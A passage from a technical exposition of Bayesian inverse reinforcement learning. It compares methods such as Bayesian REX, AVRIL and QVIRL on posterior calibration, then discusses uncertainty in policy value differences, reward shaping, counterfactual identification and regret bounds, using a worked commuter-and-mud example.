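where $\Phi$ is the total of each feature along the recorded trajectory. There are no Q-values in this formula, so nothing needs planning. The learner computes $\Phi$ once for each trajectory, and after that every candidate $w$ costs only a few multiplications.

A ranking compares trips by how they turned out, so luck now affects the evidence. If a local prefers a trip on the long road to a short trip that ended in the mud, the likelihoods of that preference at $\beta = 1$ are 0.12, 0.95 and almost 1 for mud penalties of 0, 5 and 20. The comparison counts strongly against a penalty of 0 but barely distinguishes between 5 and 20.

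To get useful features from video games, Brown and colleagues first trained a neural network on the demonstrations. They used the rankings and tasks that need no labels, such as predicting the next frame or inferring which action led from one frame to the next. They then froze everything except the last layer, whose 64 weights became $w$. With 66 ranked pairs from 12 demonstrations, a laptop drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes. They estimate that standard Bayesian inference would need more than ten hours on a graphics processor for a single sample, or over a century for all 100,000. Policies trained on the average inferred reward beat the best demonstration in all five Atari games tested.

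This speed depends on someone ranking the demonstrations, and in the Atari experiments the rankings came from the true game scores. On small grids, where Brown and colleagues could run both methods, Bayesian REX did much better than ordinary Bayesian inference when the demonstrations were poor but ranked, while ordinary inference did much better when given more than five optimal demonstrations and no rankings. The posterior also covers only the last layer's weights $w$, so if the frozen features leave out something the demonstrator cares about, no sample of $w$ will include it.

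### AVRIL's single Q-function

Chan and van der Schaar wanted to keep using ordinary demonstrations, partly because hospital records don't include rankings. Their method, AVRIL, uses variational inference, which replaces sampling with optimisation. It starts with a simple family of distributions, here a Gaussian for each reward, and adjusts the parameters to match the posterior as closely as possible.

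The obstacle is again the likelihood, which requires Q-values for every reward in the distribution. AVRIL instead trains one neural network, $Q_\theta$, alongside the reward distribution $q_\phi$, and maximises the sum over recorded transitions of

$$\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(R)\,\|\,p(R)\big) \;+\; \lambda \log q_\phi\big(Q_\theta(s,a) - \gamma Q_\theta(s',a')\big).$$

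The first term is larger when the Q-values make the demonstrator's actions more probable under the Boltzmann model. The second penalizes departure from the prior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The third links the two networks by requiring the reward implied by $Q_\theta$ to be probable under $q_\phi$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this requirement.

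They themselves call this step "theoretically suspect", because Q-values belong to one particular reward and no single Q-function can represent a distribution of rewards. But AVRIL took only one to five minutes on the control tasks where ValueWalk took hours. On intensive-care records, it predicted doctors' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics more accurately than the five other methods in the comparison. Nobody knows the doctors' true reward, however, so that experiment couldn't show whether AVRIL's uncertainty was well calibrated.

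### QVIRL and the need for covariances

In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues combined variational inference with ValueWalk's reversal in a method called QVIRL, which fits a joint Gaussian distribution to the Q-values. For each state-action pair, a neural network produces a mean, a standard deviation and a list of coordinates. QVIRL correlates the Q-values of two pairs more strongly when their coordinates are closer.

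The correlations are needed, first of all, because demonstrations reveal differences between Q-values much better than their absolute size. After 100 days of watching the commuter, the learner knows the gap between the roads to within about 0.21. Suppose it knows each Q-value only to within 5. Both statements can be true if the two Q-values rise and fall together, with a correlation of about 0.999. To predict a choice, QVIRL uses the approximation

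$$P(\text{short}) \approx \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-z)}, \qquad z = \frac{\beta\,(\mu_{\text{short}} - \mu_{\text{long}})}{\sqrt{1 + 3\pi^{-2}\beta^2\, \mathrm{Var}(Q_{\text{short}} - Q_{\text{long}})}}.$$

With the right correlation, this gives a prediction of 66%. If the Q-values were independent, their difference would have a standard deviation of about 7, and the prediction would fall to 54%. A model without correlations could bring the prediction back to 66% by exaggerating the gap between the Q-values or by treating each one as known to within 0.15, but either would misrepresent what the learner has inferred.

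Correlations along a route also matter, because a reward is the difference between a Q-value and the discounted value of the next state. Suppose a road leads to a distant goal whose reward is unknown. If the next state's value has a standard deviation of 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, the Q-value of walking towards it has a standard deviation of 9. All of that uncertainty comes from the goal, so the two values are perfectly correlated and the reward for the step itself may be known exactly. Treating the two values as independent would give that reward a standard deviation of 12.7.

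To compute rewards from Q-values, the learner also needs the distribution of the best Q-value in the next state, but the maximum of several Gaussians is not Gaussian. QVIRL replaces it with a Gaussian of approximately the same mean and variance, using a method that Charles Clark published in 1961. For two independent Q-values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the maximum has a mean of 0.56. A simpler version of QVIRL considers only the action with the highest mean. In this example, it would estimate the next state's value as 0 and so overestimate the previous step's reward by about 0.5. The simpler version still worked well in most of the QVIRL paper's tests, since one action is often clearly best.

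Because all of these terms have closed forms, QVIRL can maximise the probability of the demonstrations minus the divergence of the implied rewards from the prior, without planning or sampling.

Standard variational inference averages the log-likelihood over the fitted distribution, whereas QVIRL takes the logarithm of the average probability, separately for each recorded action. This can leave QVIRL too uncertain, however many actions are recorded. Suppose a demonstrator with $\beta = 1$ takes each of two roads 500 times. The exact posterior for the difference in value would narrow to about 0 ± 0.06. But a Gaussian of any width centred on zero predicts an even split, so narrowing it would not improve QVIRL's objective.

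### What calibration means

A posterior is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. For example, about 90% of a method's 90% credible intervals (ranges that contain 90% of the posterior probability) should contain the true value.

Exact Bayesian inference has this property if the prior and the model of the demonstrator are right. Suppose 3,000 locals reach the fork, 1,000 with each mud penalty. With $\beta = 1$, about 119 of those with $m = 0$ take the long road, as do about 378 of those with $m = 5$ and 982 of those with $m = 20$. So 66% of the locals on the long road have a penalty of 20, which equals the posterior probability from earlier. If most real locals hardly minded mud, the prior would be wrong and 66% would be too high, even if the calculation were correct.

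Researchers can test an approximate posterior by drawing rewards from the prior, simulating demonstrators who follow the assumed model, running the method and counting how often its intervals contain the true reward. Any shortfall below the intervals' stated probability must come from the approximation or from sampling error.

Ramachandran and Amir made an early check of this kind in 2007, using an environment with 16 states. They plotted their samples beside randomly generated rewards that had led to the same trajectory, and the two sets of points looked alike. In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL much more thoroughly, on 100 random 8-by-8 grids with each cell's reward drawn from a Gaussian with mean −1 and standard deviation 3. In each grid, a simulated demonstrator with $\beta = 2$ gave five demonstrations of five steps. As a reference, they used ValueWalk to draw 5,000 samples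 from each posterior.

| Method | True reward inside 90% interval | Demonstrator's action probabilities inside 90% interval | Log density at the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 91.0% | −2.43 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 91.3% | −2.44 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | 72.7% | −7.57 |

QVIRL is about as well calibrated as the reference, while nearly half of AVRIL's intervals miss the true reward. AVRIL performed this poorly even though the researchers had chosen its $\lambda$ on ten separate grids to match ValueWalk's posterior as closely as possible.

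### Why one Q-function makes AVRIL overconfident

The Bellman equation converts a complete set of Q-values into exactly one reward function, so all of the true posterior's width comes from uncertainty about the Q-values. AVRIL has only one Q-function and therefore leaves out all of that uncertainty.

Its reward distribution does still have a width, but this comes largely from the tuning parameter. Take a transition where the demonstrations put no pressure on the Q-function, and a prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The correct posterior is simply the prior. AVRIL's objective is highest when the implied reward is also 0, and what remains depends only on the variance $v$:

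$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,(v - 1 - \ln v) \;-\; \tfrac{\lambda}{2} \ln v.$$

Its maximum is at $v = 1 - \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.8$, a 90% interval would contain the true reward only 54% of the time. At $\lambda = 1$ and above, the distribution collapses to a point. The distribution narrows because the third term of the objective treats the single implied reward as if it were an observation, and narrowing the distribution around an observation always makes that observation more probable.

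The 2026 paper found similar sensitivity in a 3 by 3 grid, using a version of AVRIL that was given the transition probabilities. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the standard deviation was below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where the reference values were between 40 and 64. At $\lambda = 0.5$ it was nearly zero in almost every state, and at $\lambda = 0.1$ the posterior was essentially the prior. Someone using AVRIL on a new problem would have no reference posterior for choosing among these settings.

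### How much the calibration test shows

A method can achieve good coverage without learning anything. In this experiment, the prior's 90% intervals would also have contained the true reward in 90% of states, because the researchers drew the rewards from that prior. The log densities are a better measure of learning because they are higher when intervals are narrow as well as correct. Their size suggests that they are averages per state. If so, the prior would score about −2.52, only slightly worse than ValueWalk's −2.43. Twenty-five recorded steps can visit at most 25 of the 64 cells, so a method should have remained nearly as uncertain as before about much of the grid. With so few steps, the test also provides little evidence about long records of repeated choices, where QVIRL's objective looks most doubtful.

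Two methods can have the same coverage and still give different predictions. Turning QVIRL's average prediction of the demonstrator's choices into ValueWalk's would require moving about 21% of the probability from some actions to others. AVRIL's figure is only slightly worse, at 25%. The researchers also compare average-case and risk-averse policies, and infer that QVIRL captures the posterior's extremes less well than its mean.

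Checking each reward's interval separately also doesn't test the correlations between rewards. Suppose two cells' rewards each have a standard deviation of 3, and a policy visits each cell once. The standard deviation of its total reward could be anywhere from 0, if the two rewards offset each other exactly, to 6, if they move together exactly. A method could therefore get every interval in the table right and still be badly wrong about the uncertainty in that policy's total reward.

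A stricter test checks whether one region contains all the true weights at once. Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi (2026) ran this test in *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference*, which covers the neighbouring problem of inferring an objective from solutions to optimisation problems. They repeated each simulation 100 times, and their 95% regions contained the true weights in 93 to 99 of those runs. Some of these regions were very large. In one set of linear problems, the typical angle between a sampled weight vector and the average direction was 43 degrees after 50 observed decisions and 3 degrees after 1,000. Both posteriors were calibrated, but the first would be of little use for choosing between similar options.

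In all these tests, the simulated demonstrators followed the model that the learner assumed. QVIRL also had the correct $\beta$ and, on the grids, the correct prior and transition probabilities. The results are therefore good evidence that QVIRL approximates Bayes' rule well on small problems with few demonstrations, but they cannot show whether the assumed model is misspecified for people.

### Beyond small grids

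QVIRL also runs on problems far too large for PolicyWalk. Bajgar and colleagues applied it to Lunar Lander, where a simulated spacecraft must land between two flags, and to Highway, where a car weaves through traffic. It reached the demonstrator's level with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL and two methods that don't estimate a posterior over rewards. All the methods reached that level when given 15 trajectories in Lunar Lander or 3 in Highway. Each run took between 2 and 15 minutes on one processor core.

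They then trained it on two Atari games from pixels, which no Bayesian method for inverse reinforcement learning had done from unranked demonstrations. They compared it with IQ-Learn, a strong method that learns a single Q-function, and behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrator's actions. With 20 demonstrations of each game, the average scores were as follows.

| Method | Pong | Space Invaders |
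|---|---|---|
| QVIRL | 19.7 | 701 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | 740 |
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | 597 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | 658 |

QVIRL roughly matches IQ-Learn and also provides a posterior. Because that posterior is over Q-values, it can guide the choice of further demonstrations, which the researchers tried in Lunar Lander.

Nobody has checked whether the posterior is calibrated in these larger tasks. ValueWalk was run on Lunar Lander in 2024, but the 2026 paper doesn't compare ValueWalk's posterior with QVIRL's there, and no reference posterior exists for the Atari games. The paper reports that in both Atari games, QVIRL gave held-out actions a much higher probability than the other methods did. This is evidence that QVIRL predicts behaviour without being overconfident, but it is weak evidence about the reward, because potential shaping can change the reward a great deal without changing any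 prediction.

There are also reasons to expect worse calibration than on the grids. In continuous tasks, QVIRL estimates the divergence from the prior on batches of sampled transitions, and a coefficient, again written $\lambda$, sets how much weight this divergence gets relative to the demonstrations. Bayes' rule no longer fixes that weight, so the width of the posterior depends partly on the choice of $\lambda$. In Lunar Lander and Highway, training also adjusts the prior's width and smoothness to fit the demonstrations. Finally, luck in random transitions can distort the inferred rewards, as explained earlier.

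## From uncertain weights to uncertain comparisons between policies

A calibrated posterior describes the learner's uncertainty about the weights, but someone choosing between two roads needs to know which is better and by how much. The weights affect that answer only through the difference in value between the two policies. This difference can be nearly certain even when the weights are very uncertain, and the reverse also happens.

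### The variance of a value difference

Let $\Delta = \mu_1 - \mu_2$ be the difference between two policies' feature expectations, so that the difference between their values is $w\cdot\Delta$. If the learner's posterior over $w$ has mean $\bar w$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[w\cdot\Delta] = \bar w \cdot \Delta, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(w\cdot\Delta) = \Delta^\top \Sigma\, \Delta.$$

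Both formulas hold whatever the shape of the posterior. If it is Gaussian, the difference is Gaussian too, and the first policy is better with probability

$$P\big(V(\pi_1) > V(\pi_2)\big) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\bar w\cdot\Delta}{\sqrt{\Delta^\top\Sigma\,\Delta}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For other posteriors, the learner can draw samples of $w$, compute $w\cdot\Delta$ for each and count how many are positive. With 1,000 independent samples, the standard error of this ranking probability is at most about 0.016.

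The same samples can be used to rank multiple policies. *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (2020) proposes sampling all the policies' values jointly, scoring each possible ranking against every joint sample, and choosing the ranking with the best average score. The score should match how the ranking will be used, since someone who will use only the top policy doesn't care about the order of the rest.

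A policy ranking is only as reliable as the posterior used to compute it. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019), an early account of Bayesian REX, used a learned posterior to rank policies for the Atari game Breakout. The ranking put four partly trained policies in the same order as their true scores. But a policy that did nothing also had a high expected return, and the paper explains that a small positive reward at every step can make long, useless runs look good. The posterior ranked policies less accurately in some other games.

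### Uncertainty that two policies share

Suppose a walker is comparing two routes by their hills and gates. The posterior weights are independent Gaussians, $-3 \pm 1$ per hill and $-1 \pm 0.25$ per gate (mean ± standard deviation). Route 1 has 10 hills and 1 gate, and route 2 has 9 hills and 6 gates.

| Quantity | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Value of route 1 | −31 | 10.0 |
| Value of route 2 | −33 | 9.1 |
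| Difference | 2 | 1.6 |

Route 1 is better with probability 0.89, even though the 95% intervals for the two values, about −51 to −11 and −51 to −15, overlap almost completely. If hills are worse than expected, both routes lose nearly the same amount, so only the one extra hill affects the comparison. Treating the two values as independent would give the difference a standard deviation of 13.5 and reduce the probability to 0.56.

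Separate intervals can also make a comparison look too certain. Suppose two weights each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of −0.9, as they might if the demonstrations revealed little more than their sum. The advantage of a policy that swaps one unit of the first feature for one of the second then has a standard deviation of 1.95, but treating the weights as independent would give 1.41.

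The same issue arises when the rewards are recorded. *Bayesian Inference of Contextual Bandit Policies via Empirical Likelihood* (Ouyang, Gong and Bondell, 2026) studies one-step decisions in which a policy picks an action after seeing some context. In a simulation with 100 recorded decisions, the posteriors for two policies' values were clearly dependent. Ouyang, Gong and Bondell therefore recommend inferring the values jointly, or inferring the difference directly, which takes less computation. They also applied the method to data that mimic a trial of two obesity treatments for adolescents. The posterior probability was 0.92 that a policy choosing the treatment for each patient beat random assignment by more than 10 percentage points.

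### The two roads after one trip

At the fork, $\Delta = (-2,\ 0.3)$ for the short road minus the long one, so $w\cdot\Delta$ equals $D = 2 - 0.3m$. After the learner sees one local take the long road, $D$ is 2, 0.5 or −4 with probabilities 0.08, 0.26 and 0.66. Its mean is −2.37, its standard deviation is 2.33, and the short road is better with probability 0.34.

The Gaussian formula would give 0.15 instead of 0.34, an error that counting samples avoids. The formula fails because most of the spread in $D$ comes from one candidate far below zero, while the two candidates that favour the short road are close together above zero.

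Changing the unit of reward can also change the mean without changing the ranking probability. With the weights normalised as in Brown and Niekum, the three values of $D$ are 2, 0.08 and −0.19. If the posterior probabilities stay the same, the mean becomes +0.06, so the short road now looks slightly better on average. The ranking probability is still 0.34 because the signs are the same. Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, states the general rule that data can determine a quantity only if that quantity is the same under every equivalent version of the model.

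Now keep the posterior from that one trip and suppose that roadworks change the chance of slipping, $p$.

| Chance of slipping, $p$ | $D$ if $m=0$ | if $m=5$ | if $m=20$ | Mean of $D$ | Probability that the short road is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 1.75 | 1 | 1.27 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.5 | −4 | −2.37 | 0.34 |
| 0.6 | 2 | −1 | −10 | −6.74 | 0.08 |

The learner's uncertainty about $m$ is 1.19 bits in all three rows, but its uncertainty about which road is better is 0 bits in the first row, 0.92 in the second and 0.40 in the third. The standard deviation of $D$ grows in proportion to $p$, from 0.39 to 4.65. So the learner is surer of the ranking at $p = 0.6$ than at $p = 0.3$, but less sure of the size of $D$.

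More trips reduce the spread at a predictable rate. Putting the large-sample covariance from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour into the variance formula gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat w\cdot\Delta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\Delta^\top H^{-1} G\, H^{-1} \Delta,$$

so the standard error of a value difference falls as $1/\sqrt n$. At the original fork with $m = 5$ and $\beta = 1$, the true difference is 0.5. After 100 trips, maximum likelihood estimates it with a standard error of 0.21 and picks the wrong road about 1% of the time. Feature matching has a standard error of 0.55, because of luck in the slips, and picks the wrong road about 18% of the time. If the true difference were 0.05, the same reliability would take about a hundred times as many trips.

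### Comparing policies without knowing the reward

Because of potential shaping, the reward remains ambiguous after any number of demonstrations. But van der Laan and colleagues prove that the differences in value between policies are unambiguous, as long as the environment and discount factor are the same as the demonstrator's.

A shaping term adds $c(s_t) - \gamma\, c(s_{t+1})$ to the reward at each step, on average over next states. Along a run of $T$ steps, the discounted additions are

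$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[c(s_t) - \gamma\, c(s_{t+1})\big] = c(s_0) - \gamma^{T} c(s_T).$$

The intermediate terms cancel in pairs, and the last term vanishes as $T$ grows. This leaves $c(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Two policies with the same distribution of starting states therefore gain the same amount, so the difference between their values doesn't change.

For example, one explanation of the commuter's choices was that muddy boots carried a penalty of 5 a day, and the other was that the short road was ugly.

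| Policy | Boots at the start | Value under boots reward | Value under road reward | Value under log-policy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | Clean | −33.5 | −33.5 | −4.2 |
| Always long | Clean | −40 | −40 | −10.7 |
| Always short | Muddy | −38.5 | −33.5 | −4.2 |
| Always long | Muddy | −45 | −40 | −10.7 |

Always taking the short road is better by 6.5 in every case. The choices cannot determine how much worse it is to start with muddy boots than with clean ones, since the difference is 5 under one reward and 0 under the other.

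If $\xi$ is an invisible direction in weight space, then $\xi\cdot\Delta = 0$ for any two policies that start in the same way and stay where the demonstrator can go. Uncertainty along $\xi$ therefore adds nothing to the variance $\Delta^\top\Sigma\,\Delta$, even if it comes entirely from the prior. This is why Anna's and Ben's programs, which have opposite priors, give completely different results for muddy boots but the same 6.5.

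Shaping can change the percentage by which one policy beats another, even though it preserves the difference in their values. At the original fork with $m = 5$, the roads are worth −3.5 and −4, so the short road is 12.5% better. A shaping term that adds 10 at the start changes the values to 6.5 and 6, and the advantage to about 8%, without affecting any choice. Gao compares this to temperature. A rise from 1°C to 11°C is a 1,000% increase in Celsius but only 3.6% in Kelvin. Ouyang and colleagues can sensibly ask whether one policy is 20% better than another because they observe rewards on a scale with a known zero.

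### The log of the policy as a reward

The last column of the table uses the reward from the discussion of shaping, which is the logarithm of each action's probability. This reward has no term for the boots, but it works as well as the true reward for comparing policies on these roads. The learner therefore doesn't need to estimate the true reward. It only needs to estimate the demonstrator's policy, which is an ordinary classification problem, and how the environment responds.

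This exact form belongs to the soft model. For the ordinary Boltzmann model, the corresponding reward is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big[\ln \pi(a\mid s) - \max_b \ln \pi(b \mid s)\Big],$$

which is zero for the best action and equals the loss in Q-value for any other.

The two forms agree for the commuter but can differ elsewhere. At the fork whose long road divides into two branches, the short road's true advantage is 0.5 when $m = 5$. If the locals follow the ordinary model, the corrected form gives 0.5, but the plain logarithm gives 1.19 because it also counts $\ln 2$ against the long road for the unpredictable choice of branch. If they follow the soft model, the plain logarithm gives 0.5.

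If $\beta$ is unknown, all these differences are known only up to a positive factor, but that is still enough to determine which policy is better.

### Confidence intervals for value differences

The obvious estimator fits a flexible classifier to the demonstrator's actions and computes each policy's value from the classifier's log probabilities. But flexible classifiers smooth the data, and the resulting bias can shrink more slowly than the random error as the data grow. A confidence interval around the estimate may then be narrow and miss the true value.

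Van der Laan and colleagues remove most of this bias with two corrections. Write hats for estimates and bars for averages over the data. The estimated value of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\overline{\hat V(s_0)} \;+\; \overline{\hat\rho(s)\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_E(a\mid s)} - 1\right]} \;+\; \overline{\hat\rho(s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_E(a\mid s)}\Big[\ln\hat\pi_E(a\mid s) + \gamma \hat V(s') - \hat Q(s,a)\Big]}.$$

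Here $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy, and $\rho(s)$ compares the discounted time $\pi$ spends in state $s$ with how often $s$ appears in the data. The first term is the obvious estimate. The second corrects errors in the estimate of the demonstrator's policy, and the third corrects errors in the estimated Q-values, including errors from not knowing the transitions.

To illustrate the second term, suppose the commuter takes the short road on 65.7% of a very large number of days, but the classifier's smoothed estimate is 60%. The estimated log-policy reward for the short road is then −0.511, while the true value is −0.420. The correction adds $0.657/0.60 - 1 = 0.095$, raising the estimate to −0.416. For the long road, the correction moves the estimate from −0.916 to −1.059, against a true value of −1.070. The estimated advantage of always taking the short road therefore rises from 4.1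 to 6.4, close to the true 6.5.

The remaining error is on the order of the original error squared. A classifier whose error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$ therefore leaves a bias smaller than the random error, which shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$. The other estimates can also converge slowly, as long as the relevant products of their errors shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$. The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is then valid in large samples. It includes the uncertainty about the environment, unlike an interval computed as if the estimated transition probabilities were exact. Without further assumptions, no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller large-sample variance.

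The theorem also assumes that the demonstrator follows the soft model with a known discount factor and that the trajectories are independent. The classifier and other components must be fitted to different trajectories from those used for averaging, although the two sets can then swap roles. Every action must also have a probability above some fixed minimum in every state. This excludes a demonstrator who never errs and is demanding in practice for one who seldom does. When $m = 20$, locals take the short road on 1.8% of trips, so each recorded short trip has a weight of about 56 in the estimated value of always taking the short road.

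In simulations, van der Laan and colleagues used an environment with two continuous state variables and four actions, and repeated each experiment 300 times. The two targets were the value of a fixed policy under the log-policy reward and the value of a demonstrator who adapts to a change in the choice environment.

| Target | Trajectories | Bias without corrections | Bias with corrections | Coverage of 95% interval |
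|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | 2,500 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 93.7% |
| Fixed policy | 5,000 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 91.3% |
| Fixed policy | 10,000 | 0.082 | 0.014 | 97.0% |
| Adapting demonstrator | 2,500 | 0.115 | −0.028 | 90.0% |
| Adapting demonstrator | 5,000 | 0.083 | −0.013 | 91.3% |
| Adapting demonstrator | 10,000 | 0.064 | −0.009 | 94.3% |

With 300 repetitions, the coverage figures have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the figures of 90% and 91% probably reflect real shortfalls. The method suits surveys and web platforms better than it suits a robot with a dozen demonstrations.

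These intervals also differ from the posterior in what they mean. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true difference between the policies in about 95% of repeated samples, whatever the prior. The probability that one policy is better depends on a prior, so it has to come from the posterior. For comparisons in the demonstrator's own environment, the choice between the two methods matters less as data accumulate, because the demonstrations eventually outweigh any reasonable prior.

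One application uses records of 731 illnesses among American workers in 1987. Each day, a worker decided whether to work and whether to see a doctor. Van der Laan and colleagues estimate what would happen if doctor's visits were impossible for the first three days. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted number of visits falls by 0.225 (95% interval 0.198 to 0.251), but the value of the workers' behaviour rises by 0.38 (interval 0.31 to 0.46).

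That rise does not mean the workers are better off. The values count only the reward that depends on the recorded state and action. They leave out the private reasons that, in the economists' version of the model, lead people to see a doctor on a particular day. When those reasons are included, removing an option can never make anyone in the model better off, because they could already have declined it.

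### Which changes the demonstrations can predict

Economists have studied in more detail which "what if" questions choices can answer. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, start from a relation that every reward consistent with the observed choices must satisfy. Pick one action as a reference, with rewards $R_0$ and transition matrix $T_0$. For any other action $a$,

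$$R_a = A_a R_0 + b_a, \qquad A_a = (I - \gamma T_a)(I - \gamma T_0)^{-1},$$

where the choice probabilities and transitions determine $b_a$. The reference rewards $R_0$ are free. With the long road as the reference, the commuter's relation in clean boots is

$$R(\text{clean, short}) = 1.27\,R(\text{clean, long}) - 0.27\,R(\text{muddy, long}) + 0.65.$$

Both the boots reward and the road reward satisfy it. A change has predictable effects on behaviour if the free rewards drop out of the new choice probabilities. When the chance of muddy boots rises to 0.5, they do not. The new gap between the roads is

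$$0.65 - 0.18\,\big[R(\text{clean, long}) - R(\text{muddy, long})\big],$$

and the bracket is 5 under the boots reward and 0 under the road reward. The table gives the short road's Q-value minus the long road's after several changes.

| Change | Gap under boots reward | Gap under road reward |
|---|---|---|
| A toll of 1 on the short road | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| All rewards doubled | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Costs of short-road days halved, in muddy boots | 4.83 | 2.33 |
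| Chance of muddy boots rises to 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.65 |
| Discount factor falls to 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.65 |

Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that the pattern is general. Observed choices are enough to predict the response to adding a known amount to the rewards, rescaling all rewards by the same factor, or removing an action if the remaining actions work as before. The response to a percentage change in one action's rewards is unpredictable because the size of the change depends on the level of those rewards, which can't be inferred from the choices. The response to a change in the transitions alone is predictable only if every $A_a$ stays the same, which is rare.

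If a learner compares the policies anyway, its output won't reveal the problem. With the chance of muddy boots at 0.5, the log-policy reward still makes always taking the short road better by 6.5, and the corrected estimator would put a narrow interval around that number, although the true difference under the boots reward is −2.5. A posterior can be just as misleading. Anna's program gives $-2.5 \pm 0.7$ and Ben's gives $6.5 \pm 0.9$. The variance formula is right in both cases, but $\Delta$ now has a component along the invisible direction, where $\Sigma$ comes from the prior.

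A wrong discount factor causes a similar problem. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) recounts Magnac and Thesmar's result that choice probabilities alone cannot separate the discount factor from the rewards. The learner also cannot compare policies that use states the demonstrator never reaches, because it observes no choices there and so cannot compute a log-policy reward.

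Even when we can predict from people's choices how they would respond to a change, we may not be able to tell how much better or worse off it would leave them. If all rewards double, the commuter's new behaviour is the same under both explanations, but the value for a commuter who starts in muddy boots falls by 38.5 under the boots reward and by 33.5 under the road reward. The toll lowers this value by 6.5 under both. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that choices always determine the effect on value when the change adds a known amount to the rewards.

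Assumptions about the form of the reward, such as that the two roads are equally attractive, can make the effects of more changes predictable if they are correct. An earlier model of whether American landowners plant crops assumed that some costs of switching land use were zero, for lack of evidence about them. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added farmland resale prices as a measure of the land's long-run value to its owner, and rejected the zero costs using the combined data. The old and new models predicted the same planting response to a lasting change in crop returns, because landowners' observed choices are enough to determine that response. But the models predicted opposite changes in land use after a rise in the cost of replanting, such as a fertiliser tax might cause.

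## Bounding how far a policy falls short

A learner that has compared two policies may know which is better, but both could be much worse than a third policy it never considered. Regret measures the shortfall from the best policy available:

$$\mathrm{regret}(\pi, w) = \max_{\pi'}\, w\cdot\mu(\pi') \;-\; w\cdot\mu(\pi).$$

Each candidate $w$ can have a different best policy, so there is no longer a single vector $\Delta$ to put into the variance formula. Regret is also never negative, so errors under different candidates don't cancel. A policy that is too cautious under one candidate reward and too bold under another has positive regret under both.

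At the fork, after one local has taken the long road, the regrets are as follows.

| Cost of mud, $m$ | Posterior | Regret of short road | Regret of long road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.66 | 4 | 0 |

The long road has the lower expected regret, 0.29 compared with 2.66. Someone who has to rely on the policy may want an upper limit on its regret as well as an average. The long road's regret is certainly no more than 2, and with posterior probability 0.92 it is no more than 0.5.

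### Guarantees from matching features

The earliest guarantees hold for every reward that the features can express. Abbeel and Ng assume that each feature lies between 0 and 1 and that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. A feature's discounted total on one run then lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value, gives for $m$ recorded runs

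$$P\big((1-\gamma)\,|\hat\mu_i - \mu_i| > \tau\big) \le 2e^{-2\tau^2 m}.$$

With $k$ features, the probability that at least one estimate is off by more than this is at most $k$ times as large. Choosing $\tau = (1-\gamma)\epsilon/(2\sqrt{k})$ makes the whole vector accurate to within $\epsilon/2$, and their algorithm then matches the estimated vector to within another $\epsilon/2$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the resulting policy is within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's value if

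$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) proves a similar result with 18 in place of $2k$, ignoring approximation errors, so its formula requires fewer demonstrations only when there are more than nine features. The paper treats the problem as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights, and it assumes that the learner knows which features are good and which are bad. Its main improvement is that the learner can then sometimes guarantee that it will beat the demonstrator, whereas Abbeel and Ng's method only guarantees performance close to the demonstrator's, even if the demonstrator performs badly.

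Neither guarantee needs a prior or a model of the demonstrator's errors. But both compare the policy with the demonstrator, so they bound regret only if the demonstrator is optimal. At the fork with $m = 5$ and $\beta = 1$, the locals have a regret of 0.19, and a learner that matches them perfectly will too.

### The worst reward for a given policy

Brown and Niekum derive a simpler bound that applies to any policy, however the learner found it. Let $\mu^*$ be the feature expectations of an optimal demonstrator and $\mu$ those of the policy in question. If $\|w\|_1 = 1$, then

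$$w\cdot(\mu^* - \mu) \;\le\; \sum_i |w_i|\,|\mu^*_i - \mu_i| \;\le\; \max_i |\mu^*_i - \mu_i| = \|\mu^* - \mu\|_\infty.$$

The worst-case reward puts all its weight on the feature where the two policies differ most, so the new bound uses only the largest entry of the difference vector. Abbeel and Ng used the vector's Euclidean length, which is never smaller than its largest entry. The new bound is therefore at least as tight as theirs.

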